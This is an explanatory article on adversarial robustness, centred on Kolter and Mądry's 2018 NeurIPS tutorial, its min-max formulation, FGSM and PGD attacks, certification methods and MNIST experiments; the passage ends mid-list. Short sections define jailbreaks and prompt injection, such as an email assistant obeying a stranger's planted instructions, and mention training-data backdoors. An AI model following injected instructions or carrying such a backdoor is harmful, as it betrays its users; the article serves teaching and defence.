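# Conference tutorials and online notes that teach adversarial robustness

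## Background on adversarial examples, jailbreaks and conference tutorials

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies opponents who choose a model's inputs to make it fail. Its central concept is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), written for lay readers, OpenAI compared such inputs to "optical illusions for machines". The field developed around programs that label images. In the 2020s many of its researchers turned to chatbots and to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Newcomers have learned much of the subject from lectures at research conferences and free online notes.

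### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers relevant here are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic. Their results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. ResNet50, a standard image network, has about 25 million parameters. A photograph x is also a list of numbers, with one brightness value for each of three colors at every pixel.

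Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given image. This is the loss, loss(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The usual choice for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.996, the loss is about 0.004; if it gives the correct label 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over many labeled images small:

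minimize over θ: the average of loss(θ, x, y)

The search relies on the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, ∇θ loss, is a list with one number per parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training program computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. With α for the step size, one update is

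θ ← θ − α ∇θ loss(θ, x, y)

Nothing in the calculus singles out the parameters, however. The loss depends on the image too, so the same software can hold θ still and compute ∇x loss, which has one number for each brightness value in the picture. An attacker changes the picture in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, put the attack in the same form as training:

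maximize over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the input, and Δ is the perturbation set, the collection of changes that the attacker is allowed to make. (A defender who trains against the worst δ in Δ has to solve both problems at once, one inside the other, which is the min-max problem.)

A standard illustration of an adversarial example is the photograph of a pig in *Adversarial Robustness*, the slides for Mądry and Kolter's tutorial at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. A classifier labels the photograph "pig" with 91% probability. When Mądry and Kolter add a pattern of colored speckle multiplied by 0.005, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% probability. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is little more than one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use, and the two photographs look the same to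 a human viewer. The slide labels the speckle "noise (NOT random)" because the distinction matters. Mądry and colleagues report that random noise produces an adversarial example only a small fraction of the time, while noise calculated from the gradient does so readily.

The demonstration takes a few dozen lines of code. Zhang (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, a seminar talk that works through the online notes to the same tutorial, ran it on ResNet50, which labeled the unaltered picture "hog" with a probability of 0.9961. Zhang limited the change in each brightness value to 2/255 and took 30 gradient steps. The network then labeled the picture "wombat". Nobody had asked for a wombat: the attack only drove up the loss on the correct label, and "wombat" was where the network ended up. This is an untargeted attack. To get the airliner, Zhang ran a targeted attack, which also rewards the attacker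 for lowering the loss on a label of the attacker's choosing:

maximize over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y) − loss(θ, x + δ, target label)

After 100 steps of this the network was confident that it had an airliner.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in 2013. They had expected a network that recognizes objects well to be stable under tiny changes to its input, since a tiny change cannot turn one object into another, but they found that it was not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, lists the findings that later work took up. On some sets of photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image also often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, which researchers call transfer. Credit for the discovery depends a little on which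 work one counts. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attributes the first empirical observation to Szegedy and colleagues, but the tutorial's pig slide also cites a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues, and earlier work on evading spam filters goes back to 2004.

### Threat models and the size of a change

Calling a classifier robust means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a lecture for a university course on trustworthy AI, introduces threat models as the "rules to the game". The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, as with the wombat and the airliner.

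A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, so the attacker can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of a commercial image-labeling service does. Mądry and Kolter asked on a slide whether keeping the parameters secret makes a model safe, and answered "In short: No". An attacker can send many slightly different inputs and work out from the replies which changes help, or use the replies to train a copy of the model. Because adversarial examples transfer, an attack that works on the copy has a fair chance of working on the original.

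What the attacker can change depends first on the stage at which the attack comes. Evasion attacks alter inputs at the time of use, and the pig is one of these. Poisoning attacks alter the training data, so that the damage is done before anyone uses the model. For evasion, the threat model must also limit the size of the change, because an attacker who could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner would have proved nothing. Two measures of size are common:

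- The largest change to any single value, written L∞. A limit of ε means that no brightness value may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once.
- The Euclidean length, written L2. Square the change in every value, add up the squares and take the square root.

L∞ and L2 can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite orders. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Shifting every value by 2/255 gives an L∞ size of about 0.008 and an L2 size of about 3. Changing a single value from fully dark to fully bright gives a size of 1 under both measures. The single-value change is therefore more than a hundred times as large as the other under L∞, but only about a third as large under L2.

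Neither limit measures what people notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees greatly changes many brightness values, but people still see the same picture, and small rotations and shifts can fool good classifiers. Mądry and colleagues say that the choice of Δ depends on the domain and deserves careful thought, then adopt the L∞ limit for the rest of the lecture. The tutorial slides explicitly describe the choice of which perturbations to allow as "an important question (that we put aside)". The reason given is that a model that fails under tiny pixel changes has a problem regardless of what other changes one might want to allow. That is a fair reason to start with the L∞ limit, but it doesn't show that the limit describes what real attackers do.

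### Language models, refusal and jailbreaks

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. A language model is therefore a kind of classifier with a very long list of labels, and it has parameters, a loss and gradients like any other.

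A language model trained on a large body of text can continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses examples and ratings of replies to make the model more likely to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. This training changes the probabilities of the model's replies but does not guarantee a refusal. Developers may also put separate filters around the model.

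A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. As in the pig example, somebody searches for an input on which the training fails. Success is harder to check with text. A program can compare a classifier's output with the pig's correct label, but a person, or often another language model, has to read a chatbot's reply and decide whether it really gives the forbidden help. Researchers call this reader the judge.

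Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking. For example, an assistant that summarizes its user's email might receive a message from a stranger containing instructions, and follow those instead of the user's. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term by analogy with SQL injection (in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command), complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). The maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his distinction. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on top of the model and works only if the application combines its developer's text with untrusted text.

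The person who types a jailbreak is therefore normally the attacker, whereas the user in the email case is the victim. Not everyone follows Willison's usage. According to Pillar Security, a security company, two widely used catalogs of AI attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so figures for prompt injection in the security literature may include jailbreaks.

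### Conference tutorials

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS (called NIPS until late 2018) and ICML. A tutorial is a long lecture at such a conference, often on the day before the main program, for people who know the wider field but not the topic. *NIPS 2018 Call for Tutorials* (2018) called for nine tutorials of about two hours, three at a time. The subject had to be reasonably mature, and speakers were to give a balanced overview, not just their own results. Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry gave their tutorial on Monday, December 3. According to the NeurIPS program, it ran at the same time as one on Bayesian inference and another on visualization.

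The format has changed little since. NeurIPS's *Call for Tutorials 2026* (2026) allows 150 minutes and up to three speakers, who should make the material accessible to doctoral students from outside the area. Conferences on natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, give tutorials a three-hour slot. ACL's *Tutorial Chair Handbook*, written for organizers of those conferences, divides tutorials into introductory and "cutting edge" ones, and speakers are expected to release their materials openly or explain why not.

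Organizers invite some speakers and choose others by competition. For ICML 2026, Vernade and White (2026) describe in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials* how they invited three sets of speakers, collected 118 suggestions from the community, and then picked seven of the 52 proposals they received. They both read every proposal and looked mainly at its quality and the presenters' expertise and teaching experience. Fashion also has an influence, as about half of the 57 proposals that NeurIPS (2024) received concerned large language models. In each case the organizers judge a plan of a few pages and the presenters' record. The slides come later, so a tutorial can carry a conference's authority without the line-by-line review that a paper gets.

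Few of the people who might have wanted to hear Kolter and Mądry could have attended their tutorial. Cai and Peng (2018), in *NIPS Tickets Sell Out in Less Than 12 Minutes*, reported that tickets for the tutorials and workshops sold out in about half an hour. The organizers expected 8,000 people, but Amazon (2018) put the number of main-conference tickets released to the public at between 2,000 and 2,500. Most of the rest went to presenters, reviewers and sponsors. The material the speakers left online was open to anyone. Their slides pointed to a website with notes and code, then still "work in progress", and other teachers soon began to borrow from them.

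The pig picture makes it easy to trace which courses borrowed from the tutorial. A course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) reproduces the tutorial's slide, including its list of citations. Sharan (2025) used the picture in the first lecture of a general machine learning course, seven years after the tutorial, with the pig at 90% instead of 91% and the airliner relabeled "airplane" at 99.9%. This reuse is good evidence that lecturers knew the material, but weaker evidence of what students learned, because a lecturer can show the picture without teaching the mathematics that goes with it.

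Kolter and Mądry's tutorial and notes date from December 2018. Biggio and Fabio Roli, who came to the subject from computer security, were also giving tutorials in the same period. Natural language processing conferences began holding tutorials on attacking and defending language models in 2024, and ICML held one on jailbreaking in July 2025. By then, university courses had begun to cover the robustness of both image classifiers and language models. In spring 2024, a class at the University of Pennsylvania scheduled a guest lecture on the robustness of language models five days after its lecture on defending image classifiers. The class credits Kolter and Mądry's tutorial for some of its slides.

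## The 2018 NeurIPS tutorial by Kolter and Madry and its min-max formulation

Mądry opened the lecture with the reasons for studying robustness and closed it with the effects of robustness on ordinary learning. Kolter taught the technical middle part, which covered finding adversarial examples, proving that none exist, and training networks to resist them. In their abstract, they described the goal as machine learning that is "truly reliable and robust" and promised to emphasize formal guarantees.

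### Failures at use, in training and behind an interface

Mądry began with the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. By 2015, the best entries had a lower error rate than humans. But the contest's test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, while a model in use receives inputs from elsewhere. The pig photograph altered so that a model labels it an airliner is an extreme case, because an opponent picks the input. Rotating or shifting photographs also causes errors, and Mądry and Kolter add that training on extra rotated and shifted copies does not seem to help.

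Their slides give three reasons to care about adversarial robustness. The first is security against deliberate attacks, such as glasses that fool face recognition and voice commands that a device obeys but people cannot understand. The second is safety, because systems can also fail without an attacker. According to Packt Hub (2018), which covered the lecture a day later, Mądry's example was Tesla's self-driving cars, which sometimes drove over a divider, forcing the driver to take over. The third is "ML Alignment", a term that usually refers to making a system do what its designers intend. The only comment beside it is that people need to understand the "failure modes" of machine learning.

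An attacker can also tamper with the training data. Deep networks need so much data that developers cannot be selective about its sources. In simple models, such as a fitted line, one bad data point can spoil predictions everywhere. Deep networks seem less vulnerable to this, perhaps because they memorize the bad points, but narrower attacks can still work. Mądry and Kolter cite work in which a single poisoned training input changed many predictions, and work on backdoors, hidden triggers that give an attacker "almost total control over the model". Hiding a finished model behind an interface does not protect it either, because attackers can use black-box attacks.

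Mądry turned these weaknesses into three "commandments", which forbid training on data you don't fully trust, letting anyone you don't completely trust use your model or see its outputs, and fully trusting your model's predictions. Taken literally, they would rule out most commercial machine learning, since a company that sells image labeling to the public, for example, has to let strangers use its model. Mądry then asked "Are we doomed?" and answered no, as long as researchers rethink how they train models and treat attacks as stress tests. The rest of the tutorial covers the third commandment, and therefore evasion attacks.

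### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. A network can meet that goal and still fail at rare points very close to each photograph, which is why Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack". Their remedy is to change the goal. Before anyone counts the loss on an image, an attacker gets to make that loss as large as Δ allows:

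minimize over θ: the average of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the min-max problem. The inner maximization, in brackets, is the attack, and the outer minimization over θ is the training.

This part of the tutorial is based on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which traces min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s. Two papers from 2015 had already applied a version of the formulation to adversarial examples, but they treated the inner maximization as too hard to solve well and used a rough approximation.

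The formula is attractive because a good solution comes with a guarantee. A classifier is right when it gives the correct label more than half of the probability, which happens whenever the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over a set of images, at most about one image in ten can have a worst-case loss as high as 0.69. No attack within Δ, including those not yet invented, can therefore fool the classifier on more than about a tenth of the images. However, the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which is hard to compute.

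Both speakers wanted such a guarantee because they were tired of seeing defenses broken. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, an earlier talk on the same research, Mądry described an "arms race" in which better attacks kept getting past each new defense, while nobody learned how much robustness was possible. In a 2018 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, *15-780 Graduate Artificial Intelligence*, Kolter showed a slide about nine new defenses that other researchers broke before the conference had finished reviewing them, and concluded that "the attackers are winning".

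The order of the minimum and maximum matters. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and picks δ with full knowledge of θ. In a simple example with two models and two perturbations, model A has a loss of 0 under perturbation 1 and 3 under perturbation 2, while model B has a loss of 3 under perturbation 1 and 0 under perturbation 2. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could always choose the model with a loss of 0. When the defender commits first, the attacker can cause a loss of 3 whichever model the defender chooses.

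In their online notes, Kolter and Mądry deliberately accept the harsher order, in which the attacker moves after the model is fixed. In the chapter on training, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, they explain that the aim is a model that nobody can attack even with full knowledge of it. They grant that a real attacker may be weaker, but find "weaker" difficult to define precisely.

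### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization has an exact answer. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. It returns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. (Most linear classifiers also add a constant, which makes no difference to the attack.) If y is the correct label, the classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. Its usual loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), rises as y(w·x) falls, so the attacker wants to make y(w·x) as low as possible. After a perturbation it becomes

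y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

The attacker has no influence over y w·x. In the rest of the expression, each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose each of them separately. Since δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, the term y wᵢδᵢ can go no lower than −ε|wᵢ|, and it gets there when

δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ)

Adding up all the terms gives the lowest value that the attacker can reach:

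y w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The score therefore falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Take w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.4), y = +1 and ε = 0.25. The original score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the classifier is correct. The worst perturbation is (−0.25, +0.25), which moves the input to (0.25, 0.65) and the score to 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15. The score has dropped by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the predicted label is now wrong.

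An attacker who moved both values by 0.25 in random directions would usually fail. The four combinations of up and down change the score by +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, and only the last changes the label. With thousands of pixels instead of two values, the effects of random signs mostly cancel out, while deliberately chosen signs all move the score in the same direction.

The linear result also simplifies training. Putting the worst score into the loss gives

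minimize over w: the average of log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)))

The maximum has disappeared, leaving an ordinary minimization with a penalty on large weights. Deep networks allow no such shortcut.

### FGSM and PGD

Over a short enough distance, even a deep network's loss is close to a linear function of its input, and the gradient ∇x loss supplies the weights. Applying the linear answer to that approximation gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

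δ = ε sign(∇x loss(θ, x, y))

The sign is now positive because the attacker is raising a loss, not lowering a score. The attack moves every brightness value by the full ε and needs only one gradient. *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness* (Gu, 2021), a course lecture built on the tutorial, reaches the same formula by taking an enormous step along the gradient and then clipping each change to between −ε and ε. Every change ends up at the limit, so only the signs of the gradient matter. For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM is the best possible attack under the L∞ limit.

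For a deep network the approximation can fail well before the perturbation reaches ε, because the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

δ ← P(δ + α sign(∇x loss(θ, x + δ, y)))

Here α is the step size and P is the projection, which returns δ to Δ if a step has taken it outside. Under the L∞ limit, projecting means clipping each value to between −ε and ε. Using only the signs of the gradient keeps the steps from becoming tiny where the gradient is tiny. Under an L2 limit, the attacker instead rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker is maximizing and so moves up the gradient.

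Gu's rule of thumb is to make α a small fraction of ε and the number of steps a small multiple of ε/α. For example, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01, 40 steps can move a pixel by up to 0.4, which is enough to reach the limit from its original value. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points within Δ and keep the result with the highest loss.

### Bounding the worst case from below and from above

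PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the inner maximum. A failed PGD attack therefore does not prove that another attack will fail. Besides this kind of local search, Kolter and Mądry taught two ways to prove that a model is robust.

Exact combinatorial search relies on the fact that most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network is linear. A solver can represent each unit by a variable that is 0 or 1 and search through the patterns. For each wrong label, it finds the smallest lead that the correct label can have over it anywhere in Δ. If this lead is positive for every wrong label, the image has no adversarial example within Δ. The number of patterns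 can double with each extra unit, so the method only works for small networks. According to Gu, ordinary solvers can handle about 100 hidden units, though the limit depends heavily on the problem and on ε.

Convex relaxation lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, as if a unit could be partly on. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve much faster. The relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so its worst case is at least as bad as the real one and gives an upper bound on the attacker's success. If the correct label still scores higher than every other label in this worst case, the proof also holds for the real network. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may depend on a partly-on unit that no real input could produce.

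Interval bounds take less computation but are less precise, because they track only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. In Gu's example, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, so x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and x₁ − x₂ between −0.4 and 0.2. If a later step adds these two results, the intervals allow anything from −0.3 to 0.9, but the sum is 2x₁, which lies between 0 and 0.6. The intervals are too wide because they don't record that both results used the same x₂. Such errors tend to build up from layer to layer, until a bound can be true but too loose to be useful.

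Each treatment could in principle supply the inner step of a training method. Exact search is far too slow, since it would mean solving a hard problem for every image on every pass through the data. Training against upper bounds produces networks with proofs of robustness. Training against local search is adversarial training, and Kolter and Mądry report in the notes that it gives better accuracy in practice, both on unaltered images and against the best attacks available. Its accuracy under attack is not proven, however, and a better attack might lower it.

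### Danskin's theorem and the training gradient

To train against an attacker, one needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ. This looks awkward because the worst δ changes whenever θ does. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at the Swiss university EPFL, presents it to students as the problem of differentiating through a maximization. The answer is Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. Find the worst perturbation δ\*, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient there:

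∇θ [ the maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ loss(θ, x + δ\*, y)

The linear example confirms that holding δ\* fixed gives the same gradient. With y = +1, the worst score is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), and its gradient with respect to w is x − ε sign(w), or (0.25, 0.65). With δ\* fixed at (−0.25, +0.25), the score is w·(x + δ\*), and its gradient is x + δ\*, which is also (0.25, 0.65).

Adversarial training follows directly from this formulation. For each batch, the training program attacks every image using the current parameters θ, computes the usual gradient on the altered images, and updates θ. It then attacks the next batch from scratch because the parameters have changed. Kolter and Mądry mention two common refinements in the notes. Mixing in some unaltered images slightly improves ordinary accuracy. Starting PGD from random points prevents the network from learning a loss that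 is flat where the attack begins but steep nearby.

The theorem requires the exact maximum and a loss that varies smoothly with θ. Adversarial training of a deep network meets neither condition. ReLU units put corners in the loss, and PGD may stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest in Δ. Mądry and colleagues argue that the corners take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. They add that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update should at least reduce the loss on that adversarial example. Kolter and Mądry argue for putting a strong attack inside the training loop because they observe that, in practice, training works better the closer the attack comes to the real maximum.

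Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed a further gap in the argument in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, which gives a counterexample to the version of the theorem that Mądry and colleagues had stated for adversarial training. Even when the attack finds an exact maximum, a descent step using the gradient at that maximum can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step.

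This can happen when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the loss is (1, 0) under one of these perturbations and (−2, 1) under the other. A small step of size α against (1, 0) lowers the loss under the first perturbation by α but raises it under the second by 2α, so the worst-case loss increases. A small step in the direction (−1, −3) would lower both losses. Latorre and colleagues nonetheless call PGD training the "gold standard" for robust networks, and experiments support it more than the theorem does.

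### The 2017 experiments on digits and photographs

The main experimental question was whether PGD could solve the inner maximization well enough. A deep network's loss has many separate local maxima within Δ, so PGD's result could depend on where it started. Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. It found maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that the test could not rule out a few points with much higher loss that such attacks rarely find.

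Mądry and colleagues then trained networks on two standard data sets. The first, MNIST, contains small gray images of handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained against 40 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the network labeled 99.2% of unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack. With adversarial training, it labeled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 95.6% after FGSM. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD and to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps each. The last figure is the best one to quote because the other attacks used less computation.

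CIFAR-10 was much harder. It contains small color photographs of ten kinds of object, and here the limit was 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The larger of two networks gave these accuracies:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

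The network trained against FGSM had adjusted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, and PGD fooled it every time. Testing with FGSM alone would have made it look almost perfectly robust, since it was more accurate under that attack than on unaltered photographs. Training against PGD gave real resistance but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

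Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, they gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Separating digits together with all their allowed perturbations takes a more complicated boundary than separating the digits alone. In the last part of the tutorial, Mądry added that robust training probably also needs more data and lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and cited theorems for both.

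The MNIST success is less general than it looks. When Mądry and colleagues examined the robust network's first layer, they found that it used only three of its 32 filters, each of which compared pixels with a threshold. Thresholding suits MNIST because the images are nearly all black or white, and a change of up to 0.3 rarely takes a dark pixel past a well-placed threshold. The network learned this method through adversarial training, but it doesn't carry over to color photographs, in which intermediate brightness values matter.

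These numbers are from 2017. Mądry and colleagues published both networks as challenges for others to break. Adversarial training improved over the following years, but in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) write that scores on public leaderboards have plateaued. They attribute this partly to the min-max problem itself, because its attacker maximizes the loss, and a high loss does not always mean a wrong label.

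In an example adapted from Robey and colleagues, a classifier chooses among ten labels. Under one perturbation, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, another label 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so its answer is right even though the loss is 2.2. Under a second perturbation, the correct label gets 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.7. An attacker who maximizes the loss would choose the first perturbation, which doesn't cause an error. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize the highest-scoring wrong label's lead over the correct one, while the defender still minimizes the loss. The guarantee that comes with a very low worst-case loss still holds, but the CIFAR-10 networks' worst-case losses were far too high for it to apply.

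### Whether small perturbations are the right threat

All of these results depend on the choice of Δ. Mądry and Kolter list several options on a slide, including rotations and changes measured by another network's internal features, and leave a line for "the perturbation you need" before setting the choice aside. Five months before the tutorial, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that researchers who claim to improve security cannot set that choice aside. One of their co-authors was Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM with Shlens and Szegedy.

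Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers can change. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or add a wide border, and the viewers won't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to resemble. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show it anything. None of these attackers needs a change that people cannot see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need one and found no compelling case, although well over fifty papers on defenses used rules that limit attackers to such changes.

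Many papers justified research on small perturbations by imagining an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car needs a safe way to handle a missing sign anyway.

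They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. A defense that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack more effective. In the CIFAR-10 table, the error on unaltered images is 4.8% after ordinary training and 12.7% after PGD training, so an attacker who can submit any photograph would have a better chance against the PGD-trained network.

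Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defense against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. At the time, nobody had broken this defense within its own limit of 0.3 per pixel. When the attack could change the background freely but had to leave the strokes and their immediate surroundings alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across the image, without using any knowledge of the network, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. This did not surprise them, because Mądry and colleagues had never trained the network for such changes. Kolter and Mądry similarly say in their notes that testing a model outside its Δ is not really relevant. That is fair to the training method, but it leaves open whether the chosen Δ is relevant to security.

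Kolter and Madry reply that researchers have to deal with small perturbations whatever other changes they allow. Any realistic Δ includes tiny changes as well as large ones, since a pirate who can crop a video can also add faint noise to it. Withstanding small changes is therefore a minimum requirement, which researchers can state exactly and test automatically. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree. They write that errors found by optimization "are still just errors" and are worth removing if possible, and they suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Their objection doesn't apply to the tutorial's safety argument, which doesn't assume an attacker.

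The reply is weaker when meeting the requirement lowers ordinary accuracy. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile then depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Goodfellow, who disagreed with his coauthors on this point, argued that counting errors on ordinary test images is not enough, because some errors are much easier to exploit than others. On an undefended model, FGSM finds an error almost every time, even though the points it finds are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images. But Goodfellow also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defense related to adversarial training was better than no defense only if attackers who kept to the stated threat model supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. A network trained against PGD was not the best choice at any attack rate.

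## The companion online notes and their experiment on handwritten digits

The website that Kolter and Mądry built for their tutorial lets readers repeat the tutorial's experiments. Each chapter is both a web page and a notebook, a file of text and short programs that readers can edit and run in place. A few lines of code and their printed results follow most formulas. The code uses PyTorch, a free library for neural networks. After an introduction, the chapters cover linear classifiers, attacks on deep networks, and training against those attacks. The main experiments use MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

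Kolter and Mądry also report poor results. When a method of proof fails on their own network, they offer to "save you the disappointment" of trying it at ever smaller values of ε.

Lecturers at MIT recommended the notes as supplementary reading. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Robustness* (mythrandire, 2020), written for a class at Columbia University and posted on GitHub, condenses the chapters into one notebook and includes four trained networks for students who could not train their own. Jiaru Zhang's 2020 seminar talk goes through the chapters in order and reruns much of their code, so it also serves as a check on the published numbers.

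### Zeros and ones

The first full experiment uses only the zeros and ones from MNIST. The classifier is linear, with a constant and one weight for each of the 784 pixels. A positive score means "one" and a negative score means "zero". After ten passes through the training digits, Zhang's version got two test digits wrong, one of which Zhang thought looked odd.

The worst perturbation, −yε sign(w), depends on the image only through its label, so the attacker needs only one pattern, which is added to every 0 and subtracted from every 1. Zhang drew the pattern for ε = 0.2 and saw something like a white 0 combined with a black 1, neither of them clean. The altered digits were visibly different from the originals, but Zhang did not think they would fool a person.

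Zhang reported that the attack raised the error from 0.02% to 18.72%. On the same slide, Zhang reported being unable to reproduce the sharper drop in performance shown in the notes. The likely reason is that the code on the slides counts mistakes on zeros and ones but divides them by the size of the whole test set, which includes the other eight digits. Two mistakes out of 10,000 make exactly 0.02%, and 18.72% corresponds to 1,872 mistakes. The test set contains only 2,115 zeros and ones, so 1,872 mistakes amount to an error rate of about 89%, which means Zhang probably did reproduce the drop shown in the notes.

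Zhang then retrained the classifier with the penalty on large weights that stands in for the attack. After 20 passes, Zhang reported an error under attack of 0.45%, but with the right denominator it is 2.1% (45 mistakes in 2,115). The pattern that the attacker needs also looked more like a zero than before. The penalty discourages weight on pixels that do little to separate the two digits, so an attacker has to change the strokes that people also use to tell them apart.

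The retrained classifier got nine unaltered digits wrong instead of two. Zhang calls this a fundamental tradeoff between ordinary and robust accuracy. Seven extra mistakes are weak evidence for a general rule, although the CIFAR-10 results from 2017 are consistent with it.

### The adversarial training loop

The notes then move to all ten digits and to deep networks, for which no formula gives the worst perturbation. Zhang's rerun shows how an attack can fail for numerical reasons. Zhang first ran PGD with the raw gradient, a step size of 10,000 and 1,000 steps. One image of a zero looked unchanged, because the gradient with respect to the pixels was so small that even these steps barely altered them. Taking the sign of the gradient solved the problem. A student who stopped at the first version might have thought the network was robust on that image.

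The network in the training chapter, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, is convolutional, which means that it slides small filters across the picture. It has four layers of filters and two ordinary layers, with about 380,000 parameters in all. Adversarial training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 100 digits with their labels.
2. Hold θ fixed and attack every digit, starting from δ = 0. Take 20 PGD steps of 0.01 each, and clip every pixel's change to between −0.1 and 0.1 after each step.
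3. Add each δ to its digit and compute the average loss on the altered batch.
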